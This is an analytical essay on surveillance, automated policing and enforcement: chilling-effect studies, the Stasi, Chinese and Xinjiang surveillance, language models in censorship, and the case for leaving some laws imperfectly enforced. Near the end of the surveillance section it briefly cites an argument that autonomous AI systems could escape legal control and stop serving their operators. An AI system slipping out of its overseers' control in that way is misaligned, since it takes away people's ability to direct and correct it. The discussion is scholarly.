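Police robots are now used more for surveillance than for force. According to Tokson's May 2025 survey, Chinese robots patrol public places, scan faces and follow a wanted person until officers arrive. Others can knock a suspect over or fire a net. Several American police departments use robot dogs that carry cameras and can open doors. New York tried a 400-pound patrol robot in the Times Square subway station, but it could not climb stairs and officers had to accompany it. The city retired it in early 2024 after a few months.

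In 2016 a gunman in Dallas shot dead five police officers, and police killed him by sending an explosive to his hiding place on a robot that a person controlled remotely. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots in this way, then reversed themselves within a week after a public outcry. Tokson would ban robots from using deadly force to protect themselves, since they are property, and would normally require a person to direct any deadly force used to protect people.

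Arrests are difficult to automate because someone has to hold a struggling man without injuring him, search him, notice if he has a seizure, get him down stairs and keep him alive in a cell. Killing is easier to automate. Armies already use cheap drones to do it, and some can steer themselves to a target after an operator has chosen it. Tokson's argument therefore applies sooner to a ruler who is willing to massacre a crowd than to one who wants to jail it. A ruler who used drones this way would still need people to arm, charge and repair them, but far fewer than there were soldiers in Leipzig, and those people might never have to face the crowd.

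## Whether surveillance controls people without arrests

If people obeyed simply because someone might be watching, a ruler could keep order with few arrests and no drones. A surveillance state would then control people much as a police state does, and laws that restrict only the use of force would not address most of the harm.

Researchers study whether surveillance controls people without arrests by looking for chilling effects, in which people give up lawful speech or conduct because they fear surveillance or punishment. These effects are hard to measure because researchers cannot directly count what people decided not to say or do.

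### Wikipedia after Snowden

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether news of surveillance changed what people read on Wikipedia. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA's monitoring of the internet. If the news frightened people, fewer of them should have looked up subjects that might interest a spy agency. Penney, a legal scholar, took terrorism-related keywords from a Department of Homeland Security document and found 48 matching articles, including those on Hamas and ammonium nitrate. He then counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014.

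Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before the leaks to 2.25 million afterward, or 19%. Since readership might already have been rising or falling, Penney also fitted one line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after it:

*views* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × *month* + *β*₂ × *after* + *β*₃ × *months since the leaks*

Here *β*₁ is the trend before the leaks, *β*₂ the sudden change in June 2013 and *β*₃ the change in the trend afterwards. He removed the Hamas article, which drew huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza. Views of the other 47 articles fell at once by about 694,000, or 24%. They had been rising by 41,000 a month before the leaks, and fell by 26,000 a month afterwards.

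English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its views in the same month, so only about ten percentage points of the drop need another explanation. Penney also compared the 30 articles that people considered most sensitive, where views fell by 26%, with 25 articles about security agencies, where views showed no clear fall. After he removed two agency articles with unusual spikes, views of the rest fell by 19%, although that drop could have been due to chance. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks. News of Snowden's leaks probably discouraged some readers, but the effect was closer to 10% than 25%. An earlier study of Google searches for sensitive terms found a fall of about 5%.

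Even a drop of a tenth is notable, because the American government was not arresting people for reading an encyclopedia.

### Smaller effects in experiments

Surveillance seems to discourage some people much more than others. In a 2016 experiment by the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff, some participants read a reminder that the NSA monitors individuals online. According to Quartz's *Research finds that government surveillance has a chilling effect on online discourse*, the reminder most affected the two thirds who thought such surveillance was justified. Among them, those who believed that most people agreed with them became more willing to speak, while those who thought their view was unpopular became more likely to keep quiet, so an average across both groups would hide much of the effect.

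Penney later surveyed more than 1,200 American internet users and described the survey in Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017). Many said government surveillance would make them less likely to write about certain subjects. But the situations were hypothetical, and people often predict their own behavior badly.

Festic, Büchi and colleagues published a more thorough experiment in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026). They told 827 Swiss internet users that they were studying how people read news, and sent each of them 19 short news articles over six weeks. Each article had a 70% chance of mentioning data collection. For example, some participants read about new abortion bans in American states, while others read that women there were deleting period-tracking apps for fear that someone would use the data against them.

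After reading about data collection, participants were less comfortable sharing an opinion online, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they would search for sensitive information fell by 13%, so if 80 in 100 people would otherwise have searched, about 78 still would. Participants also became less willing to answer personal questions.

Participants who happened to receive more of these articles were not consistently more cautious afterward than those who received fewer. This was a weak test, because nearly everyone received around 13. The articles also barely changed how closely people felt watched, raising the average from 3.69 to 3.77 out of five. The Swiss participants already assumed that companies and governments were tracking them, so the experiment measured the effect of further reminders. It could not show how they would behave in a country without surveillance.

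Other researchers have found less of an effect. Festic and colleagues cite an experiment with 500 Austrian students in which learning about data collection did not significantly change their behavior. They also cite a survey of 504 people in Hong Kong, conducted before and after China imposed a national security law in 2020, which found that the law had no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government were more afraid of the law, but their fear led them to guard their privacy more carefully and engage more in politics. People who had already fled or gone to prison could not have answered the second round of the survey.

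### Penney's theory of conformity

Penney's 2025 book, also called *Chilling Effects*, tries to explain why these results vary so much. Penney thinks that when people are unsure what is allowed, they conform to what seems normal. Chen (2026), in *Book review*, compares this to passengers lining up at a bus stop although no rule requires it. The older theory holds that people censor themselves after weighing the value of speaking against the chance of a penalty, but in Chen's summary of Penney's argument, people rarely know the law well enough to do this.

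Penney argues that people feel more pressure to conform when they are observed, when they are unsure of the rules, when they receive a personal message or threat, and when whoever is watching has power over them. The Iranian police's text messages to car owners combine observation, a personal warning and obvious power. A notice that an unnamed agency may collect some data is much weaker, which could explain why the experiments found such small effects.

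In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, published on Schneier on Security, Penney and Bruce Schneier argue that AI will combine all four, and that each addition worsens the chill. Their example is Lao Duan, a Chinese man who could not repay his loans. A camera at a Beijing intersection recognized his face, and a large screen nearby displayed his name, his identity number and a message that he was untrustworthy. They also quote Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, who predicted that constant recording would keep citizens "on their best behavior" and meant this as a benefit.

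But two of Penney's four conditions depend on what the watcher can do to people. The Berkman Klein Center's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026) quotes an interview in which Penney names legal threats and threats of violence among the reasons people restrain themselves. People would be less afraid of a camera owned by a government that never punishes anyone.

Fear of surveillance is hard to separate from fear of force, as a study in Kazakhstan illustrates. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports an online survey of 5,025 people there in November 2023. Some first read that the government might be able to see their online activity, others read that encryption would protect their answers, and a control group read neither. The warning increased the share of people who avoided sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points,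 while the promise of encryption made no measurable difference. The increase from the warning was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 points among everyone else.

Less than two years earlier, the government had killed hundreds of people and arrested thousands while putting down mass protests, in what Kazakhs call Bloody January. People who followed the news closely knew which opinions were dangerous and what had happened to some who expressed them. Even without a threat, the warning reminded them that the government had recently used force.

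### How the Stasi ruined lives

East Germany is the classic case of a government that reduced open violence as its surveillance grew. In the early 1950s its courts gave opponents long sentences after show trials, and in June 1953 Soviet tanks crushed an uprising. By the 1970s its leaders wanted diplomatic recognition and Western loans, and well-known political prisoners had become an embarrassment.

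In January 1976 the Stasi issued Directive 1/76, which set out methods of *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition". Officers spread rumors that mixed truth with lies, arranged for people to fail at work and made members of opposition groups suspect one another. Sometimes they broke into apartments and moved things around to make the occupants doubt their sanity. Victims often could not tell who was causing their troubles or prove that anyone was.

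These methods made some arrests unnecessary, but the Stasi still coerced people. Its officers used what they knew about each person to decide how to hurt them. East Germany also continued to imprison people for political reasons, especially those who tried to leave the country. Between 1963 and 1989, West Germany paid for the release of more than 33,000 political prisoners.

*Zersetzung* also required a lot of labor, because an officer had to learn what a particular person valued and feared. The Stasi grew from about 43,000 employees in 1970 to 91,000 in 1989, one for every 180 people in the country. Its unofficial informers, who kept their ordinary jobs while reporting on friends, neighbors and colleagues, made up about another 1% of the population in the 1980s.

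*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) measures the lasting effects of Stasi informers. Each Stasi district office decided how heavily to spy on its territory, although the central government made nearly all other policy. Neighboring counties on opposite sides of a district border could therefore have similar histories and economies but very different numbers of informers. The paper compares such counties after German reunification in 1990.

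People in counties with more informers trusted strangers less, took less interest in politics and were less likely to say they would vote. When the density of informers rose by one standard deviation, which was a little more than a third of the average density, trust fell by a tenth of a standard deviation. Monthly income also fell by €84, and the share of time people spent unemployed rose by 1.4 percentage points. Trust declined before the economic losses appeared, and Lichter and colleagues suggest that people who trust others less invest less in education and start fewer businesses.

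These are effects of a whole system, in which people knew they could lose a university place or a job over a careless remark. Lichter and colleagues got similar results when they measured the intensity of surveillance by political arrests instead of informers. Their study is good evidence that informing damages a society for decades, but it can't show what informers would have done to East Germany without the punishments.

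### Cameras and political prisoners in China

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argued that better surveillance should increase arrests in a dictatorship rather than replace them. Without good surveillance, a ruler cannot tell committed opponents from people who merely grumble, and so has to keep the whole public content, for example by spending more on welfare. Better surveillance lets the ruler identify the few people likely to organize a protest and save money by arresting them instead.

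China introduced its Golden Shield surveillance system in stages, which happened to allow a test of this argument. The first stage linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a police blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. Counties in areas that finished this stage by 2005 then increased their spending on public security by 3.6% to 11.6% more than other counties, depending on the statistical method.

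The next stage added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared political detentions in these counties and others, using records of 4,531 detentions from 2006 to 2017. More than four fifths of the cases involved speech, association or spreading information. Before the cameras, detentions had followed almost identical trends in the two groups. Afterward, each pilot county detained about 0.1 more people a year than it otherwise would have. The average was 0.13, so political detentions nearly doubled. Local governments with more surveillance also provided less welfare and fewer public services, as the theory predicted.

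The increase is small in absolute terms, at about 66 recorded detentions a year across 660 counties. The database misses many cases, though this alone would not make detentions rise just after a county installed cameras. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the active dissidents, or that the rest had learned to hide.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition and protest using records of 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*. After unrest, local police bought more facial recognition software and more high-resolution cameras.

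The economists used the weather to test whether the purchases worked. Police bought the software where they expected trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it would have been misleading. Weather affects how likely protests are, and police do not control it. On days when the weather favored protest, unrest rose less in places that had already bought more of the software. Software that governments had bought for purposes other than public security made no such difference.

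Police departments that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers and shifted toward skilled desk jobs. That fits Xu's results, since it takes very few officers to make a few dozen extra political detentions a year. But Beraja and colleagues measured protests, so their results do not show whether people stayed home because of the cameras or because the organizers were in custody. They also warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

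Surveys suggest that cameras and databases deter some people directly. The Rutgers Center for Chinese Studies' *China Calendar* (2022) describes experiments by Xu that compared digital surveillance with surveillance by human agents. Both discouraged political participation, but people resented the digital kind less, so a government can expand it with less resistance. Chen and Zhan's *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* also found that monitoring in China led people to regulate their own behavior, but the effect weakened as they got used to it and reassessed the risk. If so, a government has to punish someone occasionally to keep people afraid of its cameras.

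In November 2022 crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities protested against Covid restrictions despite surveillance cameras, some holding up blank sheets of paper. Over the next few days police phoned or visited people whose phones had been near the protests, and later detained some of them. The government also dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

### The people behind the cameras

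The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that observers give Chinese technology too much credit. In his account, the Communist Party built an effective surveillance system well before it had good cameras, and the system still depends on organized people. The party has branches in villages, universities and state companies, and it can order all of them to help the police.

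Pei estimates that the Chinese police units that deal with political threats have at most about 100,000 officers, or one for every 14,000 people. If China had as many secret police per person as East Germany did, it would have nearly eight million.

| | East Germany, 1980s | China, by Pei's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Population | about 16 million | about 1.4 billion |
| Secret or political police | about 91,000 | at most about 100,000 |
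| People per officer | about 180 | about 14,000 |
| Informers, as a share of the population | about 1% | about 0.7% to 1.1% |

The last row suggests that China has 10 to 15 million informers, though many report little of value. Ordinary police, neighborhood officials and employers do much of the work that the Stasi gave its own staff. They keep lists of people to watch, such as former prisoners and persistent petitioners, and visit them before sensitive anniversaries. Pei adds that dividing the work among many agencies keeps any one from becoming powerful enough to threaten the party.

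Digital technology and local organizations also reinforce each other. Deng, Demes and Chen describe in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* how Xi's government combined the two between 2012 and the pandemic. A database can show that a man has bought a ticket to Beijing, but someone still has to visit him, and a neighborhood official who already knows his family can do that more cheaply than a squad of police. Buying Chinese cameras does not give a foreign dictator this network of neighborhood officials.

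Pei's argument is harder to apply to the future because language models can do some of the clerical work, such as reading informers' reports, though they cannot yet replace the people who make home visits.

### Xinjiang

In Xinjiang the government expanded data collection, police numbers and detention together. In the year after Chen Quanguo became the region's party secretary in August 2016, local governments advertised about 100,000 security jobs. Criminal arrests rose from about 27,000 in 2016 to about 228,000 in 2017. The 2017 figure was roughly a fifth of all arrests in China, although Xinjiang has less than 2% of the population. The authorities sent hundreds of thousands more people, and perhaps over a million, to camps without trial.

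The police chose many of these people using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and official records. Tokson describes checkpoints that compared people's faces with photographs taken at compulsory "health checks", and a phone app that alerted police if it detected verses from the Quran.

Human Rights Watch obtained the app that officers used with the platform and reverse-engineered it. Its 2019 report listed 36 types of people that the app marked for officers' special attention. Police could become suspicious of someone for using a lot of electricity, going out by the back door, avoiding the neighbors, driving a car registered to someone else or using WhatsApp. The app assigned an officer to find out the reason, enter it and collect more information, so it created work for the police as well as saving it.

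Leaked instructions from 2017 show how a weak clue could lead to a camp. Police searched for users of Zapya, a file-sharing app that was popular among Muslims in the region for sharing religious material. They found more than 1.8 million users and marked about 40,000 for investigation. Officers had to check each of these people, who were not accused of anything specific, and send anyone they could not clear to "concentrated training", the official term for the camps.

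The party's leaders chose to detain people on this scale, and earlier governments had carried out mass arrests with paper lists. But the platform let officials pick people out of a population of more than 20 million for habits that no neighbor would have reported, and it supplied local police with names. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares the platform with five other systems, including Flock's cameras and Britain's facial recognition vans. The use of administrative records for policing and political punishment recurs in various forms, in democracies as well as dictatorships.

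By 2021, foreign reporters visiting Xinjiang found fewer checkpoints and less visible policing, but residents were still afraid to talk. The authorities had closed some camps and moved many detainees to prisons. Surveillance may now control people there with fewer new arrests, but only because almost every Uighur family knows someone who disappeared.

### Internet access and killing in Syria

Better information can help a government that is already killing its opponents to find them, as it did in Syria. Bashar al-Assad's government lifted its ban on Facebook and YouTube in February 2011, a few weeks before the uprising against it began. The security services used the sites to find activists who were organizing on them. At checkpoints and in prisons, officers demanded passwords and read people's messages.

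The political scientist Anita Gohdes argued in *Repression Technology* (2020) that a government at war can learn who its enemies are and where they live if it leaves the internet on. Cutting the connection makes it harder for the opposition to organize, she argued, but the government loses that information.

Gohdes collected reports of killings by government forces and trained software to sort them by their circumstances into targeted and untargeted killings. A killing was targeted if the government had picked out the victim, for example because of something the person had done. It was untargeted if the victim died in an attack such as the shelling of a neighborhood. She found that targeted killings made up a larger share of the total in areas with more internet access.

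The government often cut internet access in places it was about to attack, so the pattern does not prove that access changed how it killed. Outsiders also learn less about deaths in places without internet access, which makes the records harder to compare. But the results fit Xu's findings from a much less violent country, where better information also helped the government choose its victims.

Fewer deaths or arrests are poor evidence that a government has become less repressive. A government that shells a district may kill hundreds of people and turn the survivors against it. If it can instead identify the ten organizers and kill only them, fewer people die, but it may destroy the opposition more effectively. Tokson quotes a prediction that autocracies will come to look less violent because their technology deters unrest before it starts.

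### Language models in Chinese censorship and policing

In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked set of 133,000 examples, apparently assembled to train a language model to recognize posts that were politically sensitive in China. The examples included complaints about police who extorted money from businesses, reports of rural poverty, and political satire. One used a Chinese saying that when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter, which can hint at what happens to a ruler's followers. A filter that searches for forbidden words would miss it. The leak did not show who built the system or whether anyone was using it.

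AI models also help censors monitor languages that few of them read. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defense department, reported in December 2025 that Chinese researchers were developing models to monitor public opinion in Uighur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. A shortage of trained readers had given speakers of these languages a little more room to speak freely than Mandarin speakers had.

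Police forces have experimented with AI models too. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful free model in January 2025, local police departments announced that they would use it for tasks such as analyzing case files. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned an account, apparently connected to a Chinese government body, whose user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system for tracking Uighurs that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of "high-risk" arrivals. The request doesn't show that anyone built the system.

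A case that OpenAI described in February 2026 resembles *Zersetzung*. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign against government critics living abroad. According to the reports, officials had posed as American immigration officers to intimidate one critic and forged court documents to get another's social media account removed. Hundreds of people worked on the campaign, using thousands of fake accounts. AI helped with the paperwork and some of the content, but people still did most of the work.

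Most of this evidence concerns plans, tests and single accounts. No study has yet measured whether language models have increased arrests by Chinese police or made Chinese citizens more cautious.

### What frightened people hide from their rulers

Fear can also make a government less secure, because frightened people hide what they think. In Karpa's experiment, people who followed foreign news were the most likely to fall silent. *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, a summary of the research, points out that these people know the most about the country's problems and about which answers the government wants. A president who relies on such a survey therefore hears least from the best-informed people.

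The distortion in that experiment was modest. Suppose 600 people in 1,000 support the government and 400 oppose it. If the warning silences 33 people, all of them opponents, measured support rises only from 60% to 62%. In a real dictatorship, though, opponents have usually spent years learning to hide their views, and local officials have their own reasons to report good news.

The economist Timur Kuran used the same idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Suppose ten people would like to protest. The first will protest alone, the second will join once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up protesting. If the second person instead waits for two others to go first, only one person protests, although the group is almost exactly as angry as before. A ruler who knew the group's average mood perfectly still could not predict whether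 one person or ten would protest.

The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in a 2022 essay, *Spirals of Delusion*, that AI could make dictators misread public opinion even more. A model trained on censored posts and what frightened people say will make the public look content. If officials act on its output, they produce more of the same misleading data. Dictatorships have suppressed the elections and critical press through which democracies can correct such errors.

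Xu concludes nearly the opposite, that surveillance lets rulers see through people's pretenses. Both conclusions can be right about different kinds of information. People can hide an opinion from a pollster more easily than they can hide from a phone company where they spend the night. So AI may be good at finding the members of a dissident group but bad at judging how many others would follow them. That would help a government prevent small protests but leave it unprepared for a large one.

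Good information helps a ruler only if he pays attention to it. Stasi officers reported extensively on growing discontent in East Germany in the late 1980s. Erich Honecker, the country's leader, said after losing power that he had paid little attention to such reports because he could find the same things in the Western media.

Large surveillance systems can also expose the people who run them. In 2022 someone offered to sell police records on about a billion Chinese citizens, apparently copied from a Shanghai database. In 2020 journalists at Bellingcat used leaked Russian phone and travel records to identify the security agents who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before he was poisoned. The Russian state required companies to keep much of this data, and poorly paid employees sold it.

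Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI systems that act on their own will escape the law in any country, and that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies. This loss of control would go deeper than leaks, but it is more speculative, since the systems that dictatorships have used so far have mostly done what officials wanted. Still, a ruler who replaces officers and informers with software he does not understand may have no way to tell whether it is still working for him.

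## Whether a free society needs laws that are not fully enforced

In a 1984 dissent, Supreme Court Justice William Brennan imagined a device that could instantly detect whether a person was carrying cocaine. If it also worked through walls, he wrote, police could drive through a neighborhood and identify every home with cocaine inside. In *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024), the legal scholar Jane Bambauer argues that police already have tools that come close, such as DNA matching. These tools search a lot of data but show officers only the people who very probably committed a particular crime.

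Such a device would rarely accuse the wrong person and would reveal almost nothing about innocent people, so accuracy and privacy would be weak reasons to reject it. Many civil libertarians would still object, because they think a free society depends on some people getting away with breaking the law.

### Breaking a law before it changes

The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike wrote *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013) soon after Colorado and Washington State legalized marijuana and Minnesota legalized same-sex marriage. Minnesota had banned sodomy until 2001. Marlinspike thought the new laws would probably never have passed if police had caught every offender in those states since the 1850s. He asked how voters could have decided that marijuana should be legal if nobody had ever used it. He accepted that the changes came about democratically, but argued that free speech alone could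 not have produced them, because people's experience shapes what they want, and hearing about another way of life is a poor substitute for seeing it.

Bruce Schneier quoted the essay in his blog post *The Value of Breaking the Law*, and he and Jon Penney later applied the argument to AI. They write on Schneier on Security that same-sex relationships and marijuana use were first illegal and considered immoral, then illegal but considered moral, and only then legal. During the middle stage, many people break the law and others see that little harm results. If surveillance made people too afraid to experiment, society would stay in the first stage.

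In *The right to break the law?*, Custers (2023) compares lawbreaking to the genetic variation that evolution needs. Legislators can learn from violations that a rule no longer seems fair, and they may miss this if everyone has to comply. But the comparison doesn't help decide which laws should leave room for violations, since legislators learn nothing from burglaries about whether burglary should be legal. Custers also warns that people take rules less seriously when the gap between rules and behavior grows too wide.

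Legislators can also act before the public changes its mind. Illinois repealed its sodomy law in 1961, decades before most Americans accepted same-sex relationships, when it adopted a criminal code based on a model that legal experts had written. Voters can learn from other places too, as Americans elsewhere did after Colorado legalized marijuana in 2012.

Strict enforcement may even get rid of a bad law sooner. President Ulysses S. Grant said in 1869 that he knew no method of securing the repeal of bad laws "so effective as their stringent execution". Connecticut banned the use of contraceptives but almost never prosecuted anyone for it. In 1961 the Supreme Court refused to rule on the ban, largely because the state was not enforcing it. Later that year Estelle Griswold and Lee Buxton opened a birth control clinic in New Haven, and police arrested them. A court fined them $100 each, which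 gave them a case to appeal, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down the ban.

However, Connecticut had to punish only two people to produce that case. Full enforcement of the sodomy laws in the 1950s would have sent very large numbers of gay men to prison while most voters still supported the laws. Strict enforcement is most likely to lead to repeal when it hurts people whom voters know and like.

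Test cases also depend on someone being able to break the law. Custers describes software that stops drones from flying near airports, so nobody needs to catch the pilot. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the law professor Woodrow Hartzog considers perfect prevention an even bigger problem than perfect enforcement. If technology had made it impossible to obtain contraceptives in Connecticut, police would have had nobody to arrest and Griswold would have had no conviction to appeal.

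But weak enforcement has also held back moral progress. For much of the twentieth century, police treated many assaults by husbands on their wives as private matters, and Southern officials seldom punished white people who attacked black people. Bambauer cites the legal scholar Bennett Capers, who thinks better surveillance could help communities that suffer from too much policing and too little protection. The argument from moral change is therefore a good reason to leave some room for conduct that harms nobody else, but not to leave violent crimes unsolved.

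### Mercy and bias

A legislature cannot foresee every situation in which someone will break a rule. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, quote Plato's view that no law can prescribe what is best for everyone, because people and their actions differ too much. They also borrow the philosopher Patrick Lin's example of a small branch sticking out into the road. A human driver would cross the double yellow line to get around it. A driverless car that always obeyed traffic law might stop, and the car behind could crash into it.

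An officer who saw a driver go around the branch would probably do nothing. American law excuses some violations that people commit to prevent a greater harm, such as speeding to get someone to a hospital. But a driver who gets an automatic ticket may have to take time off work to explain the reason to a judge.

An AI system could consider such explanations before issuing a ticket, but experiments with court cases suggest that language models apply the law more strictly than judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave a model a war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to professional judges. Sympathy for the defendant had influenced the judges more than precedent had. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done. Posner and Saran reminded it to consider whether the defendant had expressed regret and told it that judges can reach different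 conclusions, but they could not make it decide as the judges had.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up, used a more mundane case about a car accident, in which the court had to choose between the law of Kansas, which capped damages, and that of Nebraska, which did not. Neither the law nor sympathy had much influence on the 61 judges in the original experiment. The models mostly followed the law, and sympathy again had no effect on their rulings. Deciding a lawsuit is different from deciding whether to write a ticket, and a government could instruct a model to make specific exceptions. But officials shouldn't assume that a model will be lenient without such instructions.

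Human mercy is also unequal. Florida's fines for speeding rise sharply at 10 miles an hour over the limit, and state troopers often write down nine for a driver who was going faster. In 2021 the economists Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello found that troopers were less likely to do this for black and Hispanic drivers than for white ones. A model unaffected by sympathy would not give anyone the discount. The legal scholar Elizabeth Joh argued in 2007 that automated traffic enforcement could end many of the stops that police use as a pretext to look for other crimes.

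Automatic enforcement can still have unequal results. ProPublica reported in 2022 that households in Chicago's mostly black and Hispanic ZIP codes received camera tickets at about twice the rate of households in mostly white ones. A city can reduce such differences by moving cameras or redesigning dangerous roads, but it is much harder to find out why a particular trooper let one driver off and not another.

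### A fine set for a 1% chance of detection

Full enforcement can also make a reasonable penalty excessive. If each piece of litter does $2 of harm and police catch one litterer in 100, a city can make the average penalty equal the harm by setting the fine at $200. If cameras then raise the chance of detection and the fine stays the same, the average penalty rises in proportion. With certain detection, people would pay $200 for $2 of harm.

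The table shows what happens to someone who litters once a month.

| Chance of detection | Average yearly cost with a $200 fine | Fine that would keep the yearly cost at $24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $24 | $200 |
| 10% | $240 | $20 |
| 50% | $1,200 | $4 |
| 100% | $2,400 | $2 |

Most people would litter less, which is the purpose of the fine. But if every violation were detected, this person would have to litter 99% less to pay no more than before. That is easy enough with litter, but much harder with violations that people commit by accident, such as drifting a few miles an hour over the speed limit. The fine would also stop some violations that do more good than harm. If speeding would save a driver $20 by getting him to a job on time, and would cost everyone else $2, he would still slow down to avoid a $200 fine that he was sure to get.

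Legislators rarely do this arithmetic, and many penalties reflect what people think an offender deserves. If five years in prison is a just sentence for armed robbery, it remains just no matter how many robbers the police catch. On that view, better detection corrects an injustice, since most robbers now escape punishment. The argument about rare detection applies best to fines and other penalties meant mainly to deter.

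Bambauer wants Americans to accept far better detection of crime in exchange for fewer criminal offenses and lighter penalties. She argues that both changes must happen together. If legislators reduced penalties first, crime might rise and voters would demand harsher laws. If police got better detection tools first, many more people would face penalties too severe for what they had done.

She doubts that any legislature could make this trade, so she would have the Supreme Court impose it through the Fourth Amendment. Police would have to use the tools evenhandedly and could arrest people only for conduct serious enough to justify arrest. She calls her agenda ambitious, "almost embarrassingly so". The Court would have to retreat from *Atwater* and *Whren* to adopt it. New York's $50 cap on speed-camera fines suggests that legislators can make the trade, at least for one offense at a time.

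### One speed limit and 52 programs

Hartzog and three colleagues from West Point, the US Army's academy, tested how hard it is to automate even a simple law. They recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers to write software that would issue speeding tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the academy and had two weeks for the task. One group had to follow the letter of the law and another its intent. A third group received a detailed specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked.

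Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programs all used the same data but issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Hartzog and colleagues write that a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in an hour this way, on a route that never had more than two police cars and often had none. At $50 each, the tickets would cost over $25,000.

The programmers had to decide whether a minute of continuous speeding was one offense or dozens, and whether to allow a margin above the limit. Even with cruise control set to the limit, the car sometimes exceeded it on hills. The detailed specification reduced but did not eliminate the differences between programs. Robohub reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own software, all said no except one, who would agree if she could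 add a secret exception for herself.

Better drafting would solve part of this problem. A legislature could allow a margin of five miles an hour and count continuous speeding as one offense. But Hartzog and colleagues also want governments to keep enforcement deliberately inefficient. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and argue that a government that automates one of these should preserve human effort and judgment elsewhere in the process. They reason that legislators wrote most laws expecting enforcement to take a lot of work.

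In Modesto, California, one police officer reviewed about 40 possible red-light violations each morning and rejected about a fifth of them, giving drivers the benefit of the doubt. Iowa City went further and barred automatic traffic enforcement unless an officer saw the violation and issued the ticket on the spot. Hartzog and colleagues would also protect some ways of evading surveillance, such as wearing a mask to defeat face recognition.

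Their proposal could keep the number of penalties near the level that legislators expected, without anyone having to rewrite thousands of laws. But they don't say how much inefficiency is enough, and the proposal protects drunk drivers as well as careless commuters. Officials could also still choose which cases to pursue. If the Modesto officer had received 4,000 cases each morning and still had time for only 40, he could have picked the ones involving the mayor's critics.

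### Baseball's strike zone

Major League Baseball found a way to be lenient without leaving the decision to an official. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) studied the league's seven-year effort to automate ball and strike calls in *Inside Baseball*. A pitch the batter doesn't swing at is a strike if any part of the ball passes through the strike zone, and otherwise a ball. The rulebook defines the zone as a three-dimensional space above home plate, from just below the batter's kneecap to the midpoint between his shoulders and the top of his pants.

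In 2019 the league began testing a tracking system that used a three-dimensional zone like the one in the rulebook. Players disliked it, largely because of curveballs. A curveball drops so steeply that it can clip the zone while looking like a bad pitch. The rulebook counts such a pitch as a strike, but umpires usually call it a ball. One league executive told the researchers that umpires had warned nobody would believe a system that called those pitches strikes.

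The league therefore replaced the box with a flat plane and eventually placed it above the middle of the plate, where fewer of those curveballs would cross it. It also based the top and bottom of the zone on the batter's height, because the cameras could not measure his stance reliably enough. After testing how different zones affected strikeouts and walks, it set the top at 53.5% of his height and the bottom at 27%. For a six-foot player, the zone runs from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground.

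In a 2024 league survey, only 8% of players and coaches and 23% of fans wanted the machine to call every pitch. Both groups most often preferred to have umpires make the calls and let teams appeal to the machine until they had lost two appeals. The league adopted this system for the 2026 season. In tests in the top minor league in 2024, teams appealed only about 1% of pitches.

Wang and colleagues argue that the machine's zone is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of the rulebook. Similarly, many speed cameras ignore drivers who are only a few miles an hour over the limit, so the enforced limit is higher than the posted one.

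The league could adjust its own rule and test the results for years with the people subject to it. A police department that programs a camera to ignore some violations changes the effect of a law that legislators passed, and drivers may never learn of it. But the curveball example shows that leniency does not require discretion, because the tracking system treats pitches in the same place the same way, whoever threw them.

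### Enforcing every law and choosing whom to punish

Marlinspike's essay makes two objections that people often treat as one. The first is that if police caught everyone who broke the law, nobody could try out conduct that society might later accept. The second is that if everyone breaks some law and the government sees everything, punishment becomes "purely selective". These objections cannot both apply to the same law at the same time, because a government that punishes every violation is not choosing whom to punish.

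The table compares four ways a city could treat speeding once its cameras detect every case.

| Policy | Some violations go unpunished | Officials choose which drivers to fine |
|---|---|---|
| Fine every violation | No | No |
| Fine everyone more than 10 miles an hour over the limit | Yes | No |
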